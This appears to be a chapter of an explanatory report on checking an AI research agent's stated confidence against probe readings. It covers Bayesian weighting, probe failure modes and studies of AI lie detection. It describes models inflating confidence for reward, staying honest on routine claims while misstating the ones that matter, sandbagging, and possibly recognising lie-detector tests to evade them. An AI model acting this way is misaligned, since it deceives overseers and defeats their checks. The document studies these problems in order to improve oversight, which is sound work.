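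Bunching alone could produce the manager's result. Suppose the agent has 60%, 75% and 90% confidence in three training methods but says "90%" about each. An accurate probe would show mismatches of 0.30 and 0.15 for the first two and none for the third. If the manager looked only at the first method, she would conclude that the agent was exaggerating, but if she looked at all three, she would see that its "90%" hardly depends on what it believes. Saying "90%" without having that confidence is insincere, but it needn't be an attempt to deceive her.

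In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the small model Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. Its stated confidence scored 0.554 at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is close to guessing, while the main probe scored 0.805. The experimenter, Jon-Paul Cacioli, then trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. His planned training set used only questions the model usually got right, so it contained almost no examples of low confidence, and the score for stated confidence fell to 0.509. When he included questions the model usually got wrong, that score rose to 0.774.

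That second result suggests the model had been stating high confidence partly because it hadn't learned when to state low confidence. But Cacioli hadn't planned this version and regards it as exploratory. Nearly all the confidence levels the trained model gave were 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the training changed its answers as well as its stated confidence.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found similar bunching in a model that identifies food in photographs. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 image conditions, including a very dark one in which its accuracy fell to 22%. Token probabilities were usually much better at detecting errors, although some of these results rest on very few errors, because the model got 99 of the 100 undamaged images right. In the very dark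 images, the average token probability fell by only 0.057, so both measures stayed high and there was no large mismatch to signal the drop in accuracy.

### The same information on a different scale

In the forecasting study described earlier, the probe was much better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities but no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports discrimination scores of 0.756 and 0.758 for the two signals. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above it. For example, forecasts stated at 75% were right only 44% of the time.

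A difference in scale could produce this pattern. Suppose the research agent's statements follow the same curve, so that its "75%" corresponds to 0.44 on the probe. Despite the mismatch of 0.31, a manager who knows the curve can learn as much from the agent's number as from the probe's, because she can convert one into the other as she would convert Fahrenheit into Celsius. However, equal discrimination doesn't prove that the two signals rank every claim alike, because they could be wrong equally often but on different claims.

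The tie also didn't hold for the other two models in the study, which the researchers left unchanged while training probes on them. The probe scored 0.768 against 0.669 for stated confidence on GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.783 against 0.691 on GLM-4.5-Air. When the researchers removed cases in which the answer had leaked into the reasoning, the probe's advantage was no longer statistically clear on GLM-4.7-Flash, but it remained on GLM-4.5-Air. So at least in that model, the stated figure had lost information that no conversion could restore.

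A conversion can also hide dishonesty. If an agent always says 90% when it believes 60%, a curve fitted to its past statements will convert 90% to 60%, and the mismatch will disappear. The manager should therefore fit the curve on claims where the agent had nothing to gain by exaggerating, then check whether it also fits the claim about M.

### What the "lie detector" detected

The forecasting researchers also describe their probes as lie detectors, based on an experiment in which they removed information from the model's prompt. They took 354 forecasting questions with news articles attached, deleted one article at a time, and averaged the model's stated probability over three attempts for each version of the prompt. To check whether the written reasoning had changed too, they measured how similar the texts were in their words and character sequences.

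Removing the article moved the stated probability by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 comparisons. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated attempts at the same prompt. The researchers call this "stealth influence". In these 107 cases, the output of a probe trained to predict whether the forecast was correct moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. Across all 1,792 comparisons, including those where the researchers added a misleading article, the rank correlation between the size of the change in the probe's output and the size of the change in the stated probability was 0.565.

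When the model's forecast changed, it stated the new probability openly, and the probe's reading usually moved the same way. This is some evidence that the reading and the stated probability respond to the same information, but it doesn't show that the model lied about its confidence. Anyone comparing the two forecasts could have seen the change without a probe. The probe adds a sign that something inside the model also changed, but it doesn't identify what the model left out of its reasoning or whether the omission was deliberate.

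An unreported influence isn't necessarily a lie, either. The model would be lying if it wrote that the article had played no part while believing that it had, but leaving the article out of its reasoning doesn't amount to that claim. The model also saw only one version of the prompt at a time, so it may have had no way of knowing what it would have forecast without the article. People often can't say how much one newspaper story affected their opinion, and we don't consider them dishonest for it.

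The text measure is another difficulty, because a model can give a piece of evidence more weight while using nearly the same words. Some of the changes in probability may also be due to chance. If single forecasts varied with a standard deviation of 0.10, two averages of three forecasts each would differ by more than 0.05 over half the time, even with identical prompts. The researchers also compared the "stealth" cases with others in which the forecast had moved equally far, and found that the probe had moved less in the stealth cases (0.065 against 0.088). They take this to mean that the model processes the two kinds of case differently, but it also means that the probe responded less in the cases where a lie detector would be most useful.

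The model seems fairly open in the experiment with misleading articles. It adopted the false evidence and mentioned it on 81.2% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. A similar test for the research agent would be to remove the nine relapses from its evidence and see whether its 90% confidence changes. If it does, but the report never discusses the relapses, the manager has found an important omission, though she would still need other evidence to call it deliberate.

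### The wording of both questions

An AI's stated confidence can depend on how it is asked for. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no agreement between a numerical rating, a verbal label and a decision to answer or pass. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested smaller changes, using seven versions of the confidence question that varied the scale and used words such as "probability", "certainty" and "confidence". On its measure of stability, stated confidence scored 0.913 when the confidence question varied and 0.986 when only the request for the answer varied.

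Stronger models may be less sensitive to small changes in wording. *Look It Up* (2025) used two nearly synonymous wordings to ask GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence, from 0 to 1, on 100 questions. The correlations between the two sets of figures ranged from 0.84 to 0.88. This is reassuring about synonyms, but one wording could still have given consistently higher figures than the other, and the test didn't include changes as large as those Ghosh and colleagues tried.

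The tone of a prompt can matter as well as its content. Zhang and colleagues found that adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to token probabilities. Telling the model to reflect its internal probabilities didn't reliably help. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also finds that a model is more confident in its own answer than in the same answer supplied by the user. The manager could therefore present the conclusion about M as another team's work and ask the agent how likely it is to be true.

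The readout also depends on its prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured the answer's token probability. They tested each of five models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four question sets. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a confidence.

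The model's answer and its stated confidence stayed the same across these measurements. A model can write a correct answer in many ways, and after a bare question it may be more likely to begin with a full sentence than with the exact words being scored. In that case, the low probability reflects its choice of wording rather than doubt about the facts. Most of the change in probability came from the instruction in the prompt, and little from where the answer began.

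Kim and Kang also compared how well calibrated the two kinds of confidence were. Changing the context moved the difference between their calibration errors by 0.287 on average, almost as much as its original average size of 0.304. In 8 of the 20 combinations, it reversed which kind looked better calibrated. A laboratory that finds a mismatch should therefore repeat the readout with another reasonable prompt before drawing conclusions about the agent.

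### Probes outside their domain and wrong labels

Probes can be nearly perfect on the kind of material they were trained on and still fail on other material. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B, each trained on a different kind of truth or lie. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on. But one trained on what the paper calls "expectation inverted lying" scored about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of true and false statements, which means it mostly ranked false statements above true ones. A manager who used such a probe could see a large mismatch when the agent was sincere and right.

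A probe's name may not reveal its domain. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), some probes that developers call deception detectors have training data suited to detecting lies instead. One earlier truth probe was trained on plain factual statements, such as facts about cities, and could struggle with text formatted as a conversation. The research agent's long reports, full of code, test results and plans, differ even more from those statements.

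A probe can fail even when the information is present in the model's activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case in which a probe fitted in one context failed in another, although a probe trained on a mixture of contexts recovered the truth perfectly from the same activations. The manager can test for this by keeping the agent's activations and fitting a new probe to settled claims about training methods. If the new probe reads 0.90 for M where the old one read 0.60, the old reading was probably low because the old probe was fitted in a different domain.

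Wrong labels cause a different error, because the probe learns to predict the wrong thing. When Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatically graded answers, the people disagreed with five of the grades. In all five cases, the program had marked a correct mathematical answer wrong because of its formatting. The probes in that study predicted consistency, so these errors didn't affect their labels. But if a probe were trained to predict correctness using a grader that rejects one in ten correct answers, then where the true chance of being right is 0.90, a perfectly fitted probe would return 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That error of 0.09 would use up most of a tolerance of 0.10.

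Labels about hidden deception are probably much worse. If people had mislabeled some past methods as only hiding a behavior when the methods had removed it, the probe would learn to give low readings for successful methods. More labels from the same people wouldn't fix this, since they would repeat the mistake.

### Readings from different moments

The agent's confidence should change as it works. Suppose it has 60% confidence in M before its last experiment. It sees a 60% chance of a favorable result, which would raise its confidence to 90%, and any other result would lower it to 15%. These figures are consistent, because 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. If the probe reads the activations before the experiment and the agent states its confidence after a favorable result, the mismatch is 0.30, even though each figure was right at the time it was taken.

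According to *CALIBER* (2026), a model that reasons at length before answering can at first only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem. After reasoning, its confidence can also take into account the reasoning and the particular answer. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence stated after answering was usually better calibrated than confidence stated beforehand. The improvements were modest on the whole and largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal how hard it is.

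The timing of a confidence estimate sometimes hardly matters. The forecasting researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model answer the same questions both immediately and after reasoning. Its average stated confidence per question was almost the same either way, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set, so timing would poorly explain a mismatch in that model. Timing probably matters more for the research agent, because it gathers new evidence as it works, whereas the forecasting model had all its articles from the start.

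Internal confidence also does not always change before the written reasoning does. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared when a probe's reading shifted with when models wrote that they were reconsidering. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote this twice as often after a shift as at other times. For GPT-OSS, the written reconsideration seemed to come before the shift. These patterns changed substantially with the number of reasoning steps the researchers looked at, so it is not safe to assume either order.

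Reading the activations as late as possible brings back the risk that the probe picks up what the agent has already written, which *Why2Speak* (2026) also warns about. The best moment to read them is after the agent's last experimental result but before it writes anything about how sure it is. In a long research project, such a moment may not exist, because the agent may have written "almost certain" in its notes hours earlier.

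### Misstating confidence on purpose

None of these explanations rules out dishonesty, and a recent experiment shows how to isolate it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, even if it fails. Before each task, the agent reports high or low confidence, and the user decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. If she does it herself, she doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded.

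The researchers put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task, so misjudging its own ability couldn't explain any inflation in its reports. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. When it had to estimate its own accuracy on real tasks, it continued to inflate its reports, which became less calibrated and less informative.

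Their mathematical analysis of a two-round version explains why honesty is unstable here. A user who believes the agent is honest treats a failure after a confident report as bad luck, since even an honest agent sometimes fails. The agent can then bluff without damaging its reputation, so always reporting honestly isn't an equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side can gain by departing from). Likewise, if M fails, the agent can point out that it left a 10% chance of failure.

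An agent's low stated confidence can also be strategic, so the manager can't infer that an agent is honest because it sounds modest. An agent that expects to fail may understate its confidence so that the user doesn't delegate the task and never sees the failure. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) likewise distinguishes strategic overconfidence, which makes a claim more persuasive, from strategic underconfidence, which helps a model avoid commitment or blame.

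The 56% comes from a game that rewarded inflated reports, so it isn't an estimate of how often research agents misstate their confidence in a laboratory. But the same design can be used there. If the evidence stays the same and only the incentive changes, a change in the stated figure can't come from a change in the evidence.

### Telling the causes apart

Each test in the table changes one thing about the comparison and keeps the rest as similar as possible. In every case, the agent states 90% for M and the readout first gives 0.60.

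| Cause | How it could produce the mismatch | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers are on different scales | "90%" and 0.60 mark the same place in the agent's ranking of claims | One conversion curve, fitted where the agent had nothing to gain, removes the gap on new claims without changing their order |
| The two procedures answer different questions | The readout gives the chance of certain words, while the statement concerns whether M works | The gap closes when both procedures ask about the same claim in the same terms |
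| Stated values bunch near the top | The agent says about 90% whatever it believes | It also says 90% about claims with plainly weak evidence, even when exaggeration would cost it something, while the readout varies |
| The probe is outside its training domain | A probe trained on simple facts misreads research on deception | A probe fitted to correctly labelled claims about training methods gives about 0.90 from the same activations |
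| The probe's labels were wrong | People had marked successful methods as failures | Correcting the labels, with the same training examples, raises the reading to about 0.90 |
| The readings come from different moments | The probe read the activations before the last experiment | The same probe gives about 0.90 after the last result, before the agent writes how sure it is |
| The AI misstates its confidence on purpose | The agent believes 60% and gains if the laboratory adopts M | The statement follows the agent's incentives in both directions, while the evidence and the readout stay the same |

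Bunching and a difference in scale can look alike on a single claim, but a conversion curve helps only with a difference in scale. If the agent says 90% about everything, no curve can show which claims it believes more strongly. Ferdous saw this in practice when he rescaled one model's confidence using undamaged images. The calibration error fell in most conditions but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 on very dark images.

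A test for deliberate misstatement needs a control, because irrelevant text can also raise stated confidence. The manager could run the agent three times, telling it first that the laboratory will reward it if M is adopted, then that the laboratory will reward caution, and finally something of the same length about office furniture. If the stated figure rises in all three runs, the extra text may be responsible. If it rises in the first, falls in the second and barely moves in the third, while a sound probe stays at 0.60, deliberate misstatement becomes a serious possibility. The agent could still produce this pattern without planning to mislead her if it had learned in training to please the listener.

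A negative result doesn't rule out dishonesty either, because the agent might recognize the test or have a reason to promote M that none of the offered rewards affects.

A gap can also have several causes. Suppose a reading taken after the last experiment gives 0.70 instead of 0.60, and a conversion curve from neutral claims raises that to 0.83. The remaining gap of 0.07 is within the tolerance of 0.10, so the manager no longer needs dishonesty to explain it. But with enough possible corrections, she could explain away almost any mismatch. She should use other claims to choose the prompt, the time of the reading and the conversion before she looks at the agent's figures for M.

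## How far should each result move the estimate that the AI is sincere?

When the manager fixes the prompt, timing and conversion in advance, the check on M gives her either a match or a mismatch. Neither result settles whether the agent is sincere, because sincere agents sometimes produce mismatches, for example because the probe is badly fitted, and insincere agents sometimes produce matches. How much the result should change her mind depends on how often each of these happens and how likely she thought insincerity was before the check. The rates in the calculations below are illustrative unless a named study measured them.

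### Bayes' rule for a single check

The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 5% chance that the agent is insincere means odds of 1 to 19. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, a result changes these odds by multiplication:

odds after = odds before × P(result | insincere) / P(result | sincere)

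The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, how many times as probable the result is if the agent is insincere as it is if the agent is sincere. The starting 5% is the *base rate*, the share of such statements that are insincere.

Suppose the initial probability of insincerity is 5%, and that 70% of insincere statements and 20% of sincere ones produce a mismatch between stated and internal confidence. A mismatch then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.20 = 3.5, which raises the odds of insincerity from 0.053 to 0.184 and the probability from 5% to 15.6%. A match has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375, which lowers the probability from 5% to 1.9%.

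Counting statements gives the same result. Of 1,000 statements, 50 are insincere and 950 are sincere. The check finds mismatches in 35 of the insincere statements and 190 of the sincere ones, so only 35 of the 225 mismatches come from insincerity. A mismatch therefore raises the manager's estimate that the agent is insincere from 5% to about 16%, but the agent is still probably sincere. Of the 775 matches, 15 are insincere statements, so a match raises her confidence in the agent's sincerity to 98.1%, a small increase because she was already 95% confident.

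Each row of the table changes one thing about the first.

| What changes | Base rate | Mismatch if insincere | Mismatch if sincere | Insincere, given a mismatch | Insincere, given a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 70% | 20% | 15.6% | 1.9% |
| Insincerity is more common | 30% | 70% | 20% | 60% | 14% |
| Fewer sincere statements set off the check | 5% | 70% | 5% | 42% | 1.6% |
| Fewer insincere statements escape it | 5% | 95% | 20% | 20% | 0.3% |
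| The probe is outside its domain, which changes both rates | 5% | 60% | 50% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Both rates are equal | 5% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |

Reducing false alarms makes a mismatch much more informative but hardly changes how informative a match is. To rely on matches, a laboratory has to reduce the share of insincere statements that produce a match. A stricter tolerance helps, but it also turns more sincere statements into mismatches.

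The base rate of insincerity matters as much as the quality of the probe. After the same mismatch, the agent is probably sincere if the base rate is 5% and probably insincere if it is 30%. Two managers who agree on the likelihood ratio can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they start from different base rates.

When the two rates are equal, the check provides no evidence about sincerity, even if the probe performed well elsewhere. Some probes do even worse outside their domain. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), using a probe matched to the kind of deception in one dataset raised the discrimination score from 0.374 to 0.697. A probe that scores 0.374 does worse than guessing, so a mismatch could even be evidence that the agent was sincere.

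### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

Governments have had a similar problem with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.50 is chance. That is generous, since the median in the laboratory data it reviewed was 0.86.

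If examiners set the test to catch 80% of the spies, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail it, so only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. A failed test has a likelihood ratio of 5, higher than the manager's 3.5, but because only one in 1,000 employees is a spy, failing is still far from enough to show that someone is a spy.

With a stricter threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. Failing the test multiplies the odds that an employee is a spy by about 51. Passing it lowers the chance only from 0.10% to 0.08%, so a pass gives almost no reassurance. The National Research Council concluded that such screening should at most trigger a detailed investigation. It also warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other security measures.

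The rates for spies don't apply to AI. A research agent may be insincere far more often than one employee in 1,000 is a spy. If so, a mismatch would deserve more weight than a failed polygraph.

### When ten mismatches mean less than one

The manager could get stronger evidence by repeating the check on more of the agent's claims. If the results were independent given whether the agent is sincere, she could multiply their likelihood ratios. Ten mismatches would then multiply the odds of insincerity by 3.5¹⁰, or about 276,000, and she could be practically certain that the agent is insincere.

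But one badly fitted probe can produce all ten mismatches. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the probe is faulty in a way that gives a mismatch on every claim, whatever the agent believes. To keep the overall rates at 70% and 20%, a sound probe must give mismatches on two thirds of insincere claims and one ninth of sincere ones. The table shows the probability that the agent is insincere after consecutive mismatches, starting from 5%.

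| Mismatches in a row | If results are independent | If the probe may be faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 39% | 19% |
| 3 | 69% | 16% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.7% |

After two mismatches, each further one makes the manager less suspicious of the agent. Even an insincere agent's stated confidence would match a working probe's reading about a third of the time, so a long run with no matches suggests that the probe is faulty. Seven mismatches and three matches would be much more worrying than ten mismatches, because the faulty probe in this example never produces a match. Real probes rarely fail so completely, and one that misreads only some subjects would be harder to recognize as faulty.

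Matches can share a cause too. If there were a 10% chance that the probe was only copying the number the agent was about to state, the probability of insincerity would be 3.0% after ten matches in a row, higher than the 1.9% after a single match.

A fault in the software around a probe can also distort every result. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to reproduce a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. The released code set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the method called for averaging the scores over each answer first. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% on the same kind of test and missed more than a quarter of the deceptive answers. Anyone who had treated a clean result as evidence of honesty would have been far too confident each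 time.

The manager would learn more from repeating the test if she varied whatever might be at fault. She could use a second probe with different training data and software, and run both probes on claims where the agent has no reason to mislead her. If the first probe also shows mismatches on nearly all of those claims, a fault in that probe is the likely cause.

### Honest on everything except the claim that matters

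Even if the probe is perfectly sound, a run of matches on routine claims could also mislead, because the agent may misstate its confidence only when something important depends on it.

Economists have studied the human version of this strategy. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust an agent whose motives are uncertain. The agent becomes credible by behaving reliably, and in some situations it then benefits from exploiting that credibility. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) contrasts a player who always does what it announces with an opportunist who can do otherwise. A patient player can secure a high payoff by building a reputation for honesty, so the opportunist may have good reason to keep its word for a long time.

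Before any checks, the manager might put 95% on the agent being sincere about everything, 4% on it misstating its confidence throughout its work, and 1% on it doing so only for decisive claims like the one about M. She then checks 20 routine claims, and all of them match. If these results are independent, an agent that misstated its confidence throughout would almost never get 20 matches, so she can practically rule that out. But a selectively insincere agent is honest on routine claims and matches just as often as a sincere one. The odds between those two therefore stay at 95 to 1, and the probability of selective insincerity rises slightly, to 1.04%.

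A thousand more routine matches wouldn't change that figure. A match on M itself would lower it to about 0.4%, and a mismatch would raise it to 3.6%. The 20 routine checks were still useful, because without them a mismatch on M would have left the manager's estimate of insincerity at 15.6%. But that benefit depends on her assumption that most insincere agents are insincere about everything. If all of her original 5% had been suspicion of selective insincerity, the routine checks would have done nothing, and a mismatch on M would still bring her estimate to 15.6%.

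An AI can be selectively insincere without having a long-term plan. If people graded only the headline results of the agent's earlier projects and preferred successes, training could have taught it to exaggerate headline results and report everything else accurately. Cooney and colleagues raise the more strategic possibility that a capable model may recognize a test of lie detectors, lie obviously during it, and save subtler lies for real use. They know of no study that has examined this directly for lie detection.

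The manager needs checks on other claims that the agent would have the same reason to misstate. For example, the laboratory could ask the agent whether to adopt another method for which the laboratory already has a decisive result that the agent hasn't seen. The laboratory will have fewer of these checks than routine ones, but each bears on the most important possibility, that the agent misstates claims when it has a reason to.

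### Overstating and understating confidence

An agent with a reason to sound modest might say 60% when it believes 90%. This understatement can do lasting damage because a laboratory that rejects M may never discover that M worked.

The manager loses information if she records only the size of a mismatch and not its direction. Suppose that, among claims the agent states at 60%, it overstates its confidence in 4% and understates it in 1%. The readout is too low to match the stated 60% for 75% of the overstated claims, and too high for 50% of the understated ones. For sincere claims, it is too low 15% of the time and too high 5% of the time. The total mismatch rates are still 70% for misstated claims and 20% for sincere ones.

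A low readout then raises the probability of overstatement from 4% to 17%, and a high readout raises the probability of understatement from 1% to 9.5%. The high readout is stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10 against 5 for the low one, but it leads to a smaller probability because understatement was less common to begin with. After a match, 1.3% of the claims are overstated and 0.6% understated, so understatement makes up a larger share of the remaining misstatements than it did before the check.

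With a tolerance of 0.10, the check can't detect understatement in a claim stated at 90%, because no probability is more than 0.10 above 0.90. But the difference between 90% and 99% can matter a great deal, since it is the difference between failing once in ten cases and once in a hundred. A manager who cares about this should set the tolerance in log-odds, where 0.90 is further from 0.99 than from 0.60.

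The evidence on real detectors also suggests that their error rates differ by type of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to answer whether they had lied. Detectors trained on other types of lie were nearly unable to catch *sandbagging*, in which a model hides an ability or performs badly on purpose. But a detector trained on models that denied being able to handle pictures made of text did work on models that deliberately played bad chess. Understating an ability differs from understating confidence in a research result, so these results suggest only that one error rate may not cover both overstated and understated confidence.

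### Where could the rates come from?

To replace the illustrative figures, a laboratory needs to measure the base rate of insincerity and how often sincere and insincere statements each show a mismatch. Base rates in benchmarks vary widely with the situation. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on software development tasks and found what it calls active deception in 49.88% of cases under neutral conditions, 55.60% when the prompt offered a reward and 68.45% under pressure. For one model, GLM-5.2, the offer of a reward lowered the rate from 62.50% to 49.17%. These tasks were designed to reveal deception, so 50% is a poor guess for ordinary research. If half of statements were insincere, a match would still leave a 27% chance of insincerity, using the illustrative mismatch rates of 70% for insincere statements and 20% for sincere ones.

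The mismatch rate for sincere statements is probably easier to estimate, using settled claims on which the agent had nothing to gain. For insincere ones, researchers need cases in which they know that a model said something it didn't believe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks reliably labelled examples of strategic deception, in which an AI tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They give three reasons why apparent examples may be something else:

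- The behavior may be a reflex. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have no more of a plan than an opossum playing dead.
- The model may be playing a role. One prompt from the MASK benchmark, described earlier, makes the model a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the scene like fiction, complete with descriptions of its posture and expression.
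- The prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to talk it out of this. It may have been sincere when it said it was Qwen.

They find several ways around these problems useful but insufficient. Researchers can label a response deceptive when the model openly plans to deceive in its written reasoning, but they then label as honest any deception it doesn't write down. They can train a false belief into a model, but they still have to show that the training worked. An agent's actions outside constructed tests give better clues to its beliefs, but those actions also have more possible innocent explanations.

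Researchers can also look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. This is closer to what the manager needs, because sincerity doesn't depend on intent either. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) uses a varied set of tests built around such statements. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes. If its answers to an easy and a hard version of a question contradict each other, it may only have guessed on the hard one, as *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) acknowledges.

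Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, did more than most to verify what their models believed. They trained 13 models to hide something and kept only cases in which the hidden belief appeared in the model's written reasoning. One model had learned to treat every user as a woman. Asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine word forms. Asked whether it thought the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, and then denied it.

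On lies that the researchers had prompted, three detectors based on activations or token probabilities had median *balanced accuracies* of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained liars, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared:

balanced accuracy = (P(alarm | lie) + 1 − P(alarm | honest)) / 2

At a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the detector raises alarms equally often for lies and honest statements, so an alarm is no evidence of lying. The illustrative rates of 70% and 20% correspond to 0.75, and the out-of-domain rates of 60% and 50% to 0.55. So for a model that had learned to lie in training, the out-of-domain row of the first table may be closer to the truth. But balanced accuracy doesn't determine the likelihood ratio. A detector that catches 31% of lies with 1% false alarms and one that catches 70% with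 40% false alarms both score 0.65, but an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 31 for the first and 1.75 for the second.

Cooney and colleagues point out that all such tests are circular, because researchers have to detect a lie in some other way before they can prove that the model believes the opposite of what it says. The examples they collect therefore leave out the lies that nobody can detect, so detection rates may look too high. A judge model that could read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to choose the cases.

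Detectors can also look worse than they are when nobody has verified what the tested models believe. According to Cooney and colleagues, two earlier kinds of detector performed close to chance in many settings on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies by Kretschmar and colleagues. But when Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of trained models, including some from Liars' Bench, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If a model wasn't lying, a detector that didn't flag it made no mistake. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other ways of auditing it.

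Labels are also noisy even when researchers assign them carefully. Hopkins and colleagues identified apparent lies much as the MASK benchmark does, then had GPT-5 review them, and about 25% of the labels changed. Suppose a quarter of the statements labelled insincere are really sincere. A check that flags 70% of insincere statements and 20% of sincere ones would then appear to catch only 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 57.5% of insincere statements. Labelling errors could also make a detector look better than it is, if it had learned the same superficial cue that misled the labellers. The detectors in the Hopkins study scored 0.95 at ranking lies of the types they had trained on and about 0.70 to 0.75 on new types.

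Published error rates may use different units. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified reports on records of an agent's work. Its discrimination was excellent, at 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. The detections are counted per run and the false alarms per turn, so dividing 56.8 by 2 to get 28 doesn't give a valid likelihood ratio. If each honest run had 30 turns and errors were independent, 45% of honest runs would have at least one false alarm, and the ratio would be about 1.2. The probe also used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records from a Gemini agent, so its success doesn't show that anyone can read a deceptive agent's own confidence.

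The manager needs to know how confident the agent was, and even a perfectly labelled set of lies would cover only whether it believed a statement. Arghal and colleagues told a model its true chance of success, and a laboratory could adapt that experiment to get labels for confidence. It could give its agent a stated probability, reward it for exaggerating, and record how often the check found a mismatch when the agent did exaggerate. The agent would have been told its confidence instead of forming it from months of experiments, so the resulting rate would still need testing on claims closer to the one about M.

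Until then, the manager can work with ranges. If the base rate is between 5% and 30% and the probe's rates are between 70/20 and 60/50, a mismatch puts the probability that the AI is insincere between 5.9% and 60%, and a match puts it between 1.9% and 26%. These ranges overlap so much that learning how well the probe works on claims like this one could matter more to her than the result of the check.

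## How should each result affect the decision to rely on a conclusion?

A match lowers the probability that the agent is insincere about M from 5% to 1.9%, and a mismatch raises it to 15.6%. But whether the manager should use M on the laboratory's next model depends on how likely M is to work.

### From sincerity to the chance that M works

To get from one probability to the other, she needs to know how often the agent's claims at 90% are true when it is sincere and when it isn't. Suppose the figures are 70% and 30%, with insincere claims doing worse because the agent says 90% about methods it privately doubts. If q is the probability that the agent is insincere, then

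P(M works) = 0.70 × (1 − q) + 0.30 × q = 0.70 − 0.40q

Before the check, q is 5% and M has a 68% chance of working. A match raises this chance to 69% and a mismatch lowers it to 64%. A match can't raise it much further, because even certainty that the agent is sincere would only bring it to 70%.

The agent's track record has a much larger effect. The table varies only how often sincere claims made with 90% confidence turn out true.

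| Sincere 90% claims that are true | M works, before the check | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 50% | 47% |
| 70% | 68% | 69% | 64% |
| 90% | 87% | 89% | 81% |

A manager with limited time should therefore check the agent's record before she commissions a readout. The record also has to come from claims like this one. The forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the news articles in its prompt contained the answer, but on only about 26% to 33% when they didn't. No file in the laboratory contains the answer about M, so a record built on questions the agent could look up would greatly overstate its accuracy on this kind of claim.

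Current models can also be good at one part of research and poorly calibrated on another. After an exercise with teams of biologists, Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos 5.2 highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis, but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and the importance of technical details (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

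All of these figures assume that the check's result is evidence about whether M works only because it is evidence about whether the agent is sincere, so a sincere claim is equally likely to be true after a match or a mismatch. This assumption is reasonable if mismatches among sincere claims come from something irrelevant to M, such as a badly chosen prompt. It is wrong if the readout contains information about M's chances of working that the agent's stated confidence leaves out.

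### Using a mismatch as a correction

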